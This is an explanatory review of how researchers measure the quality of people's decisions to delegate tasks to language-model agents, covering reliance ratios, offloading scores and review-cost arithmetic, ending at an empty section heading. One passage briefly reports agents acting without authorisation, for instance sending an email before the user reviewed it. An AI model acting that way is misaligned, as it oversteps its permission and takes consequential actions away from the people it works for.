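# Measuring delegation quality for multistep tasks handed to language-model agents

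## What counts as a good decision to hand over a single task?

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a browser. People now give agents software and research work that would take a person hours or days. Delegation means giving an agent all or part of a task while the person remains answerable for the result. Delegation quality is how close the chosen division of work and checking came to the best one available, taking all drawbacks into account. It is hard to measure because nobody observes the best division directly. Judging a choice means comparing it with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened under another choice, such as doing the task without the agent.

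Suppose a developer at an online shop has two days to let customers download their past orders as a spreadsheet. The job splits into subtasks, each with its own goal: choosing the file's columns, writing the code that builds it, writing tests, and updating the help page. She might choose the columns herself and hand over the rest to an agent, which is partial delegation. The agent returns a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code base, which a maintainer reviews and then merges or sends back. She also picks a review depth, meaning how much of the agent's work she checks and how closely, from reading its summary to working out the result again herself.

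She can delegate too much or too little. If she lets the agent choose the columns and the file ends up containing private notes that support staff wrote about the customer, that looks like over-delegation, meaning she handed over work she should have kept. If she spends an afternoon typing forty routine tests that the agent could have produced in minutes, she has under-delegated.

Developers consider more than the agent's chance of success when deciding whether to delegate a task. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, lists their reasons for working without one: doing the task themselves would be faster or easier (59%), they wanted to understand the problem or practise a skill (51%), or guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the work itself (38%). A developer who keeps a task to learn from it may be right to do so even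 if the agent would have done it well, so judging these decisions only by the finished code would get some of them wrong. Developers can also delegate to different degrees. The questionnaire in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) has five levels, from no delegation, through small tasks in which the developer keeps every decision, to open-ended tasks with minimal specification.

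Researchers built the standard measures for a much smaller decision than any of these: whether to accept one piece of advice.

### Taking advice

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and one's own judgement when the AI is wrong. To measure it, an experimenter has to know what the person would have answered without the AI. A two-stage experiment, borrowed from older research on how people use human advisers, records that answer. The person answers a question alone, then sees the AI's answer, then gives a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance and found some version of this design in 20.

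*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced the two ratios now in common use. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of items on which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of items on which the person kept their original answer, out of those where the person was initially right and the AI was wrong.

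$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switched to the AI}}{\text{person first wrong, AI right}} \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{\text{kept own answer}}{\text{person first right, AI wrong}}$$

Both measures range from 0 to 1, and a person who scored 1 on both would follow all the good advice that mattered and none of the bad advice.

Suppose two developers, Ana and Ben, each judge whether 100 small code changes contain security flaws, one change at a time, and their first answers are identical. An AI adviser then gives its own verdict on each change.

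| First answer | AI's answer | Items | Ana right at the end | Ben right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| All | | 100 | 73 | 49 |

Ana switched to the AI's answer on 21 of the 30 items where it would have corrected her, so her RAIR is 0.70. She kept her own answer on 12 of the 20 items where the AI would have misled her, so her RSR is 0.60. Ben's RAIR is 0.30 and his RSR is 0.

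A measure of agreement would not distinguish Ana from Ben. Both end with answers that match the AI's on 79 items, and both switched on 29 of the 50 items where they had first disagreed with it. Yet Ana finishes with 73 right answers and Ben with 49, fewer than the 60 he started with. Agreement counts good and bad switches alike, and it also counts items on which the person and the AI already had the same answer. Raees and Papangelis found agreement rates in eight of their studies and switching rates in eight, and they point out that neither measures whether the reliance was appropriate.

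Conditioning on whether the advice was correct helps only partly. Ben ends up with the right answer on 49 of the 70 items where the AI was right, so he seems to follow good advice 70% of the time. But he already had 40 of those 49 right before the AI answered. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because, when a person's initial answer, the AI's answer and the person's final answer all match, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies the same exclusion.

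Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged sixteen reviews and received a small payment for every correct answer. The AI classifier judged 86% of reviews correctly overall, but the researchers chose the sixteen so that it was right on exactly half. Participants who saw only the classifier's verdict had an RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%. A second group also saw which words had driven the verdict. Their RAIR was higher, at 38.9%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, while their RSR was similar, at 69.5%.

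In the plain-advice group, people abandoned a correct answer on 28.1% of the items where the AI was wrong (an RSR of 71.9%) and a wrong answer on 29.6% of the items where it was right. These rates are almost equal, as one would expect if people were mostly sticking with their first answer. This suggests that they could not tell when the advice was wrong, although Schemmer and colleagues read the high RSR as a sign that they could. People who saw the highlighted words may have been somewhat able to tell good advice from bad, since they switched on 38.9% of the items where the AI was right and 30.5% of those where it was wrong.

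How high the two ratios should be is a separate question. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person with the AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. Ana meets this standard, scoring 73 with the AI, compared with 60 on her own and 70 for the AI alone. Neither group in the hotel experiment met it. But suppose Ana could not tell the AI's correct verdicts from its wrong ones. Her best policy would be to follow it every time, since it is right more often than she is. She would score 70, with an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, even though she had chosen the best policy available to her.

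*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a formal statistical basis and can lead to contradictions. It proposes defining reliance as the probability of following the AI's recommendation, and comparing people with a rational decision-maker facing the same task. This separates losses caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from losses caused by failing to tell good signals from bad ones. This seems the right standard for delegation, because a person who chose well given what she could have known may still get a bad result. The shop developer's leaked notes show over-delegation only if she had reason to keep that decision herself.

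### Handing over the task unseen

*Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) defines a delegation decision as one made without any information about the AI's solution to the task at hand. The person therefore has to estimate how well both they and the AI would do on that particular task, whereas someone deciding whether to accept advice has an answer to evaluate.

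Fügener and colleagues tested how well people decide which tasks to delegate. Participants classified 100 photographs, choosing among ten labels for each, and one group could pass any photograph to an image classifier without seeing its answer. They knew the classifier's overall accuracy and earned the same for a correct label whether they or the classifier supplied it. A sensible strategy was to label the photographs they were sure of and delegate the rest. People working alone got 71.7% right, people who could delegate got 74.0% (a difference that was not statistically significant), and the classifier alone got 77.0%. So people who could delegate did worse than they would have done by delegating everything.

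The researchers also simulated the reverse arrangement, in which the classifier kept the photographs it was confident about and passed the rest to a person, and accuracy rose to 87.0%. When people did the delegating, they missed these gains because they misjudged their own ability. They delegated easy photographs less often, as they should, but among the hard ones their delegation rate was unrelated to difficulty. In a second experiment, the researchers explained the rule to one group and enforced it for another by automatically delegating every photograph the participant reported doubt about. Enforcement raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, to the classifier's level but no higher. These experiments used a 2018-era image classifier and paid crowd workers, but a better AI would not obviously correct people's misjudgment of their own ability.

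Good delegation also depends on whether a person's beliefs about the AI are accurate. In experiments reported in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants let the AI decide more often when they were more confident in its accuracy.

Few studies have the same people make both kinds of decision. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) did so in *AI, Take the Wheel*, with 23 experienced quiz players and 16 AI teammates. On some questions, an AI teammate could buzz in and answer by itself, and the team could control it only by muting it beforehand. On others, the team gave its own answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates, and then chose a final answer, as in the two-stage experiment.

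The teams did well when they could see the answers. They failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where it would have helped, and gave up a correct answer because of a wrong AI one in 1.7%. Muting is harder to score because there is no first answer to compare with. Gor and colleagues estimated how many points each team would have won had it muted at another moment, and compared that with an ideal policy with perfect foresight. Eight of the nine teams gained by muting, and those teams captured 79% of the possible gain. But only 9% of the muting decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, when the AI teammate might already have lost the team points. Gor and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is limited because, when an AI teammate buzzes early and gets the question wrong, nobody can know whether a human would have got it right.

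In practice, a person can also hand a task over and check the result. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) asked 56 technically trained participants, after each answer an AI gave about a video, what they would do with a similar task in future. Participants chose to use the AI and verify its output in 58.7% of 392 trials, to reject it in 29.1% and to delegate fully in 12.2%. Even when they rated their trust as high, they chose to keep some control about four times in five. Participants were only stating intentions and had nothing at stake, so the results are weak evidence of how much checking people would really do.

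Whether handing over a task was a good decision also depends on what the agent does along the way. Advice has no effect until the person acts on it, but an agent may send an email before the person has reviewed it. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, uses the term "delegation regret" for cases where people rated the output a success but still regretted that the agent had acted without authorisation. This regret was most pronounced in an email task. A measure that checks only whether the final answer was correct would count those cases as good delegation.

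### Where the single-decision measures stop

RAIR and RSR are exact because the experiments behind them are simple. Raees and Papangelis note that most of this work concerns one-off choices to accept or reject advice on questions with a fixed answer, and that 20 of their 22 studies used people with no particular expertise in the task. Delegation in the photograph experiment is easy to score for the same reason. The scoring relies mainly on five assumptions, and the shop developer's two-day job violates all of them.

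- There is one item, which stands alone. In the two-day job, a poor choice of columns on the first morning spoils the code, the tests and the help page built on it, so reliance has to be judged at intermediate steps as well, which is what He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, set out to do.
- There is one yes-or-no choice. The developer decides which subtasks to hand over, how much freedom to give the agent and how closely to look, and she may take a subtask back at noon; Chiatti and colleagues accordingly propose recording the scope of the handover, the checking and the recovery of control together.
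- There is a known right answer. The download may work for most customers and fail for orders in a second currency, which calls for partial credit, a score between failure and success for work that meets only some of its requirements.
- Checking costs nothing. Reviewing a thousand changed lines can use up much of the time the agent saved, and *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes supervision as work in its own right, which developers divide between themselves and further agents.
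- The outcome is known at once. The pull request may contain a hidden defect, a fault that was present at acceptance and that nobody had noticed, and the rework (the time spent correcting, redoing or discarding delegated work) may begin only weeks later, when a customer with ten thousand orders clicks the button.

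## How have single-decision measures been extended to tasks with many steps?

RAIR and RSR can be measured only when the person has one answer, the AI has another, and the person chooses between them. The shop developer makes few such choices in her two days with an agent. She asks for something, reads part of what comes back, asks for a change, keeps some of the code and rewrites the rest. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that the usual measures fail here partly because nobody can cleanly separate the person's contribution from the AI's over many turns. A long output can also be partly right, so a person may sensibly keep one part and reject another.

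One proposal is to judge reliance by whether the person reached their goal. People who rely on the model have relied appropriately if they reach the goal and over-relied if they miss it. People who miss the goal without the model have under-relied if only the model would have got them there. These definitions don't require a right answer for every step, but they fit delegation badly. A developer who spends an afternoon typing forty routine tests reaches her goal, so she doesn't count as under-relying, even if an agent could have written the tests. Someone who hands over a task and fails counts as over-relying, even if she would have done worse alone.

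Two other approaches measure what happens during the task. In one, He and colleagues kept RAIR and RSR and added scores for the steps that lead to the final answer. In the other, *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) estimated what share of the work a person passed to the AI, regardless of whether the answers were right.

### Scoring the steps of a claim

He and colleagues used fact-checking because a claim breaks easily into smaller ones. One of their claims was that Edgar McInnis wrote poetry in his spare time, won the Newdigate Prize in 1925 and took a master's degree at Oxford in 1930. The claim is true only if all three parts are true. In their AI system, GPT-3.5 split each claim into its parts. A second language model then judged each part against passages from Wikipedia, and the system combined the answers into a verdict.

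The 233 participants, all online crowd workers, each judged ten claims, five true and five false. The AI's verdict was right on seven of the ten, close to its 67.7% accuracy on the larger pool the claims came from. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's verdict and answered again. The four groups differed in how much of the AI's working they saw and in whether they had to go through the steps themselves.

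| Group | Before the AI's verdict | Shown with the verdict | Final accuracy | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Judge the whole claim | Nothing more | 71% | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Steps shown | Judge the whole claim | The AI's answer on each part | 67% | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Step by step | Judge each part in turn | The AI's answer on each part | 66% | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Step by step with ratings | Judge each part and rate every passage | The AI's answer on each part | 62% | 0.52 | 0.46 |

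Two further measures apply to the people who worked step by step. He and colleagues call the first one appropriate reliance at intermediate steps. For a person who judges $N$ claims with $M$ parts each, it is

$$\text{AR-Intermediate} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is 1 if the person judged part $j$ of claim $i$ correctly and 0 if not. With ten claims of three parts each, the measure is the share of the 30 parts the person judged correctly. The average was 73%.

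The other measure, AR-Evidence, covers how people used the evidence. Each part came with three Wikipedia passages, and the group with the extra duty rated every passage as useless, partly supporting the fact, fully supporting it or contradicting it. AR-Evidence is the share of those ratings that matched an expert's, averaged over parts and claims:

$$\text{AR-Evidence} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i,j} \frac{a_{ij}}{p_{ij}}$$

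Here $p_{ij}$ is the number of passages shown with that part, and $a_{ij}$ is the number of those passages that the person and the expert rated the same. Participants averaged 64%.

Although it is named for "appropriate reliance," AR-Intermediate measures how well people did the steps themselves, using a breakdown and passages that the AI had supplied, because they judged the three parts before seeing the AI's answers on them. A step-level RAIR would need a second answer on each part, given after the person had seen the AI's, but participants gave a second answer only on the whole claim. AR-Evidence is closer to a measure of reliance, because the system had chosen the passages and a person who rated one useless was choosing not to rely on it.

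He and colleagues expected step-by-step work to make people's reliance more appropriate, but it did not. The group that saw only the verdict had the highest accuracy, RAIR and RSR, though the differences in RAIR were not statistically significant. Showing people the AI's steps without having them do the steps themselves lowered RSR from 0.73 to 0.47, so people gave up correct answers more often when they saw the steps behind a wrong verdict. Judging the parts first recovered most of that loss, but the step-by-step group also agreed with the AI less often overall, including when it was right. RSR is noisy here because the AI was wrong on only three claims, so each person's RSR rests on at most three answers.

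The researchers conclude that step-by-step work helps when the AI's advice is misleading, but their results for individual claims only partly support this. On the three misleading claims, the step-by-step group averaged 34% correct, compared with 24% for people who merely saw the AI's steps and 34% for the verdict-only group. The step-by-step group did better than the verdict-only group on two of the claims (26% against 9%, and 63% against 59%) and worse on the third (15% against 33%).

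The step-by-step format's two wins were on false claims that the AI had called true, and its one loss was on a true claim that the AI had called false. Across all ten claims, people working step by step did slightly better than the verdict-only group on the false claims (69% against 66%) and much worse on the true ones (63% against 75%). This may be because one mistaken doubt is enough to reject a true claim. Someone who judges each part correctly 73% of the time, with independent errors, will get all three parts of a true claim right only 39% of the time ($0.73^3$). Splitting the task may therefore have made people readier to answer "false", which helps when the AI has wrongly called a claim true. Ten claims are too few to distinguish this effect from a real improvement in spotting bad advice.

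Requiring each person to rate 90 passages was meant to make them read the evidence closely, but it made the results worse. Final accuracy fell to 62%, the lowest of the four groups, and people judged fewer of the parts correctly than those who worked step by step without the ratings. They also reported more mental effort than any other group. Participants earned a flat £4 plus five pence for each correct decision, so professionals with more at stake might do better. Still, requiring more checking can leave people with less attention to check well.

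He and colleagues also split everyone who worked step by step into two halves by AR-Intermediate. The more accurate half reached 70% on the final answers and the other half 58%. The more accurate half also had higher RAIR (0.59 against 0.41), but RSR was almost the same. The researchers take this as evidence that careful work at the steps makes the method effective. But they did not assign anyone to be careful, and a good reader would do well on both the steps and the final answers. Even the more accurate half only matched the people who had seen only a verdict.

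He and colleagues acknowledge that the parts of a claim in this experiment were largely independent, but the parts of a software task rarely are. If the agent writes flawless code for the shop developer's badly chosen columns, an evaluator has to decide whether that code counts as a correct step. Counting it as correct hides the damage from the bad columns, while counting it as incorrect penalizes the same mistake several times.

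He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, handled a simple case of dependence by scoring an agent's plan and its execution separately. Their 248 participants used an agent for six simulated errands, such as booking a flight or paying off a credit card. Depending on their group, participants could edit the agent's plan, approve or correct each action, do both, or do neither. All of them reported whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome and whether they trusted the execution. The study counted trust in a plan as calibrated if the participant trusted a plan that experts had given full marks, or distrusted one that they had not. It judged trust in the execution the same way, but against whether the result was correct.

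With separate scores, a researcher can distinguish people who missed a bad plan from people who missed a botched action. Letting people intervene fixed some faulty plans and execution errors, but it did not make their trust better calibrated, and in some tasks their edits made the plan worse. The researchers suspect that plausible-looking plans misled people, which would be a problem for anyone who reviews an agent's plan and then lets the agent run. The agent used GPT-3.5, so its error rate is a poor guide to how often current agents fail.

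### Estimating how much of the work went to the AI

The offloading score compares what a person did with what they would probably have had to do without the AI, so it can be calculated without knowing the correct answers.

Software on the person's computer records clicks, keystrokes and screenshots, and language models turn the recording into a list of $n$ steps, such as editing a style sheet or asking an assistant for a new layout. GPT-5.2 then picks out the steps that involved AI and rewrites each one as the steps an average person would have taken to reach the same result alone. Its instructions ask for steps about as large as the ones around them, neither single keystrokes nor a whole file at once. Putting these sequences in place of the AI-assisted steps gives a longer, imaginary workflow of $m$ steps. The offloading score is the share of it that the person was spared:

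$$\text{offloading score} = \frac{m-n}{m}$$

Suppose the shop developer's recording has 12 steps. She did nine of them without AI, including choosing the columns and trying out the download. In the other three she had the agent write the export code, write the tests and update the help page. If, without AI, the code would have taken her five steps, the tests four and the help page two, the imaginary workflow has 9 + 5 + 4 + 2 = 20 steps. Her score is (20 − 12)/20 = 0.4.

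The score depends heavily on the imagined steps. If the model had assigned three steps to the code and two to the tests, $m$ would be 16 and the score 0.25, even though the developer's actions were the same. In Padmakumar and colleagues' recordings, only about 10% to 16% of steps involved AI, yet the average scores were between 0.3 and 0.45. Each AI-assisted step must therefore have represented about five to eight imagined ones.

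In one recording, a participant accepted a batch of AI-written changes that adapted an app to small screens. The model replaced this single step with nine, including finding the right files, editing three sets of style rules, saving the result with a description, and several checks, such as trying the app at phone widths and running the tests. If neither the participant nor the agent tested the changes, the score still counts the missing tests as work the AI saved. A careless handover can therefore score the same as one in which the agent tested its own work.

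The formula also counts every step equally, so ten seconds spent accepting a change weighs as much as ten minutes spent reading it. Because the imagined person is average, an expert who could have written the export code in two steps gets the same credit for offloading it as a beginner who would have needed eight.

Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools when they are short of time, so Padmakumar and colleagues tested whether the score was higher under a tighter time limit. Forty freelance developers each built a small web application, such as a break timer or a recipe finder, with any AI tools they liked. Half had up to one hour and half had up to four. The average offloading score was 0.451 in the one-hour group and 0.308 in the four-hour group (p = 0.018), and it was higher in the one-hour group for each of the four applications.

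None of the four simpler measures they compared it with separated the groups at the usual 5% threshold.

| Measure | One hour | Four hours | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| Share of final code traced to the AI | 0.152 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| Self-reported mental demand | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |

The number of exchanges with the AI and the share of time spent using it did not separate the groups either. This is weaker evidence for the offloading score than it looks, because the share of code traced to the AI was almost three times as high in the one-hour group, and with 20 people in each group, a p-value of 0.072 is not clearly worse than one of 0.018. The proportion of steps that involved AI also separated the groups (16.4% against 9.7%, p = 0.03), and calculating it does not require imagining a workflow. So the trial supports counting steps, but it provides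 little evidence that including imagined steps improves the measure.

The checks on the imagined steps are also modest. Twenty participants each rated five replacements from their own recordings, and they called over 60% of them reasonable and 15% unreasonable. In a separate test, the model's imagined workflows resembled recordings of people doing the same task more than recordings of other tasks. This shows that the steps were on topic, but not that there were the right number of them, which the score depends on. The researchers also confirmed that the score falls when they replace some AI-assisted steps in a recording with the imagined human ones, but it has to, since each replacement raises $n$ and leaves $m$ unchanged. More reassuringly, the scores barely changed when a different model wrote the imagined steps.

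Alongside the single number, GPT-5.2 labelled what each request was for and what the person did with the result. These labels are less precise but closer to what a manager would want to know about partial delegation. Compared with developers who had four hours, those with one hour more often had the AI carry out a piece of work (38.5% of interactions against 29.6%) and more often reused its output almost unchanged (25.6% against 11.9%). Those with four hours used it more for planning and rejected more of its output. The labels cover only visible activity, though, and regular AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) said they kept prompting and approving without judging the content.

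### When is a high score a bad sign?

Padmakumar and colleagues say that whether reliance is appropriate depends on the goal, so an evaluator has to choose an outcome before judging a high offloading score. They chose understanding of the code, since a developer who does not understand a program will struggle to maintain it. After finishing, participants answered ten questions about how their own application worked, and a language model graded the answers against the code from 0 (incorrect) to 1 (fully correct). The researchers treated an average of 0.33 ("partially correct") as good enough. If understanding falls steadily as offloading rises, over-reliance begins where the average score drops below 0.33.

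Across all 40 developers, offloading and understanding were only weakly correlated (−0.145), well within what chance would produce in a group of that size. About 30% of the participants had moderate to high offloading scores but understood their code well. When the researchers excluded this cluster, the correlation strengthened to −0.440, and they used the remaining participants to set a threshold. The two correlations may not be directly comparable, because the first relates offloading to whether a person reached the 0.33 mark, while the second seems to use the understanding score itself.

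Excluding the cluster is hard to justify when testing the link between offloading and understanding. The cluster consists of the people who offloaded a lot and still understood their code, so removing them was bound to strengthen a negative correlation. The researchers' reason for treating them separately is that they used the AI to learn, but only five of the eleven who answered the survey said they had used it for features they could not have built alone. A better test would identify the learners before measuring their understanding, then check whether the pattern holds in a new group.

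An independent experiment gives some support to the idea that how people use AI matters, as well as how much they use it. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 people write one small Java method with an AI chat assistant and another without it. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces of code and asked the participants to find them. People found 11% more errors in the code they had written themselves and finished 20% faster. Understanding was significantly worse among those who relied heavily on the assistant and engaged little with the task. The tasks were tiny and the assistant was a modest model running on the researchers' own hardware, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents that write whole applications. Among the earlier experiments that Oertel and colleagues review, one with 52 developers found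 poorer understanding of an unfamiliar code library after AI use, while another with 21 people found no major difference.

Choosing understanding as the outcome also means that the method can detect only excessive offloading. Padmakumar and colleagues consider over-reliance alone because, they argue, using AI is more likely to harm understanding than to help it. Their interviews suggest that some developers may also under-delegate. Two developers with low scores said that they had not known how to use the tools effectively, and when the researchers showed them other ways of working, they said they would have used AI more. If the chosen outcome had been speed, their low scores might have been a cause for concern.

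### Would a different split have been better?

In the fact-checking experiment, the researchers decided who would do what, rather than leaving it to the participants. In the step-by-step groups, the person and the AI both judged every part.

The step-level results suggest that it might have been better to let the AI judge most of the parts and have people check only the doubtful ones. The AI was right on 26 of the 30 parts (87%), against 73% for the people. This division of work would depend on someone knowing which parts were doubtful, and no group in the experiment worked that way.

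The offloading score uses only one counterfactual, in which the person does everything without AI. Suppose a colleague of the shop developer does the same job and also scores 0.4, but she lets the agent choose the columns and writes the tests herself, and the file ends up containing the support staff's private notes. Even a test of how well each woman understands her code might not distinguish them. To judge who divided the work better, an evaluator would need to estimate how much effort the job would have taken under each split, including the briefing, checking and repairs, but the recordings show only the split that each woman used.

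## When does handing over a subtask pay once briefing, checking and repair are counted?

Whether it pays to delegate a single subtask, such as the export code in the online shop, depends on seven quantities. The developer could write the code herself in $h$ minutes. If she hands it to the agent, she spends $b$ minutes on the briefing and $r$ minutes on review. The agent's work is sound with probability $p$. If it is faulty, her review catches the fault with probability $d$, and she spends $f$ minutes on repair. If her review misses the fault, she accepts a hidden defect that later costs $L$ minutes. The expected cost of delegating is therefore

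$$C = b + r + (1-p)\,\bigl[\,d f + (1-d)L\,\bigr]$$

and delegating pays when $C$ is less than $h$.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the export code would take the developer 60 minutes to write by hand ($h = 60$). Briefing the agent takes 5 minutes, the agent gets the code right 80% of the time, and repairing a fault she has caught takes 40 minutes. A fault she misses takes 200 minutes to deal with, because someone must handle the customer's complaint, trace the cause and change code that others have since built on. She can skip the review, skim the code for 2 minutes and catch a quarter of the faults, or study it for 10 minutes and catch three quarters.

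| Review | $r$ | $d$ | Expected cost (minutes) | Expected cost with $L$ left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 45 | 5 |
| Shallow | 2 | 0.25 | 39 | 9 |
| Deep | 10 | 0.75 | 31 | 21 |

For deep review, the sum is 5 + 10 + 0.2 × (0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 200) = 31 minutes. All three options take less time than doing the work by hand, and deep review takes the least. If the evaluator stops timing when the developer accepts the code, $L$ drops out and the ranking reverses, so accepting the code without looking at it scores best.

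The extra 8 minutes of deep review pay for themselves because they catch more faults before those faults become expensive. In general, going from one review depth to a deeper one pays when the added review time is less than

$$(1-p)\,\Delta d\,(L-f)$$

where $\Delta d$ is the increase in the share of faults caught. Here that comes to 0.2 × 0.5 × 160 = 16 minutes. If the agent were right 98% of the time, the same 8 minutes would save only 1.6, and shallow review would be cheaper than deep review (10.2 minutes against 16.6). Skipping the review would be slightly cheaper still, at 9 minutes. With these figures, deep review is best when the agent is right less than 90% of the time, shallow review between 90% and 95%, and no review above that. But if a missed fault cost 50 hours instead of 200 minutes, deep review would again be the cheapest at 98%, by more than 20 minutes.

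Watching only a few of these jobs could easily give the false impression that skimming the agent's code is better than studying it. In 80 of every 100 jobs the code is sound, and the developer who skims it finishes 8 minutes ahead of the one who studies it. She loses time in the 15 jobs where she misses a fault, each of which takes her 207 minutes in all.

The formula also omits defects in the developer's own code. If one in ten of her versions hid a 200-minute defect, the by-hand figure would rise from 60 to 80 minutes. The formula leaves out what she learns by doing the work, which many developers give as a reason for keeping a task. It also leaves out the agent's running time, which is reasonable only if she can do something useful while she waits.

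### When someone else pays for the missed fault

So far, all the lost time has been the developer's own. Suppose instead that a support team deals with most of the consequences, so that a missed fault takes only 50 minutes of her time out of a total of 200. She then expects to lose 15 minutes per job with no review, 16.5 with shallow review and 23.5 with deep review. Skipping review is best for her, but deep review would save the company 14 minutes per job, because the company loses the full 200 minutes when a fault is missed.

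*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict more generally. A worker decides whether to delegate and how much effort to put into checking, weighing the chance of success against the effort. The institution that employs them values success more highly and bears less of the effort. The worker's best choice is always to do the task by hand, delegate without checking, or delegate and check. Because the best choice switches at thresholds, a small change in how well a worker can spot errors may move them from one option to another.

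Huang and colleagues also show that a better AI can make matters worse for the institution. As the AI improves, more workers who are poor at spotting errors find it worthwhile to delegate without checking, including some whose own work would have served the institution better. These results are mathematical and rest on assumed costs and abilities, so they show that this can happen but not how often. A worker can delegate sensibly from her own point of view and still delegate too much from her employer's, so an evaluator has to decide whose costs to count.

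### OpenAI's "try once, then fix it" calculation

A simpler version of the cost formula appears in a study of professional work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, had experts compare what language models produced with what a human professional had produced for the same request. They then asked how long the work would take if an expert tried the model once, reviewed the result, and did the whole task over when it was not good enough. The expected time is

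$$M + R + (1-w)H$$

where $M$ is the model's running time, $R$ the review time, $H$ the time an expert takes unaided, and $w$ the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's work to the human's. On the 220 tasks they analysed, $H$ averaged 404 minutes and $R$ averaged 109.

| Model | Share of tasks won ($w$) | Speed-up from running time alone | Speed-up with review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
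| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× |

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, compared with 404 minutes for an expert, which made it about 90 times faster. But reviewing its work takes 109 minutes, and an expert would have to redo the 61% of tasks it failed. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, which is a speed-up of only 12%. With GPT-4o, this process would have been slower than having the expert do the whole task. At GPT-5's running time, a model has to win about 28% of tasks for delegation to break even. Newer language models win more often, but even if GPT-5 had won every time, the 109 minutes of review would have limited the speed-up to about 3.6 times.

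In the terms of the cost formula, Patwardhan and colleagues set $b$ to zero, $d$ to one and $f$ equal to $h$. The first two assumptions favour delegation. Setting $b$ to zero leaves out the effort of writing the requests, which were already written for the benchmark. That effort improves the results, since GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length by removing context. Setting $d$ to one assumes that the reviewer always recognises poor work, but two expert graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

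GPT-5's estimated speed-up of 1.12 assumes that the reviewer redoes every losing task from scratch. Other experts who re-examined GPT-5's losses most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the human's, and only about 29% of their ratings called it bad or catastrophic. If the reviewer redid only the bad or catastrophic work, the speed-up would be roughly 2.2. However, models won less often on longer tasks, so the tasks that needed redoing were longer than average. Multiplying the average failure rate by the average task length therefore understates the time spent redoing them.

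Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts put about 3% of GPT-5's losses in that category, which is slightly under 2% of all tasks. If the reviewer missed every one of them, a cost equal to about 47 hours of work per mistake would cancel the average saving of 44 minutes per task. A wrong diagnosis or an insulted client could easily cost that much.

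### Is a 50% chance of success enough?

Estimates of $p$ for long tasks often start from a language model's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a group that tests AI systems, defines a model's 50% horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long people take to do the same task. METR (2026) rejects the inference that a model is ready to take over any task shorter than its horizon, partly because some tasks where reliability is critical and checking is hard are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

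The export code shows how far the required success rate can move. At $p = 0.5$, delegating with deep review costs 55 minutes, which barely beats 60 by hand, while shallow review costs 87. Now change only what a fault costs and how easy it is to find:

- If a perfect test took one minute to run, delegating would pay at any success rate above 10%, even if every failure meant writing the code from scratch.
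- If a missed fault cost 50 hours and the developer could do only the shallow review, delegating would pay only above about 97.7%.

The horizon is the same in both cases, so it can't settle the question alone. It may also overstate $h$. METR thinks its human times are probably too long because the people who set them knew less about each task than a professional doing similar work in their day job. If the shop developer, who knows the code base, would need 40 minutes instead of 60, delegating at $p = 0.5$ with deep review would no longer save time.

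A longer horizon does not necessarily mean less human work either. METR expects that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. In the formula, halving $1-p$ while doubling $f$ and $L$ leaves the expected cost of faults unchanged. Current benchmarks also provide little evidence about the success rates that matter most for risky tasks. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves.

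### Why subtasks cannot be scored one at a time

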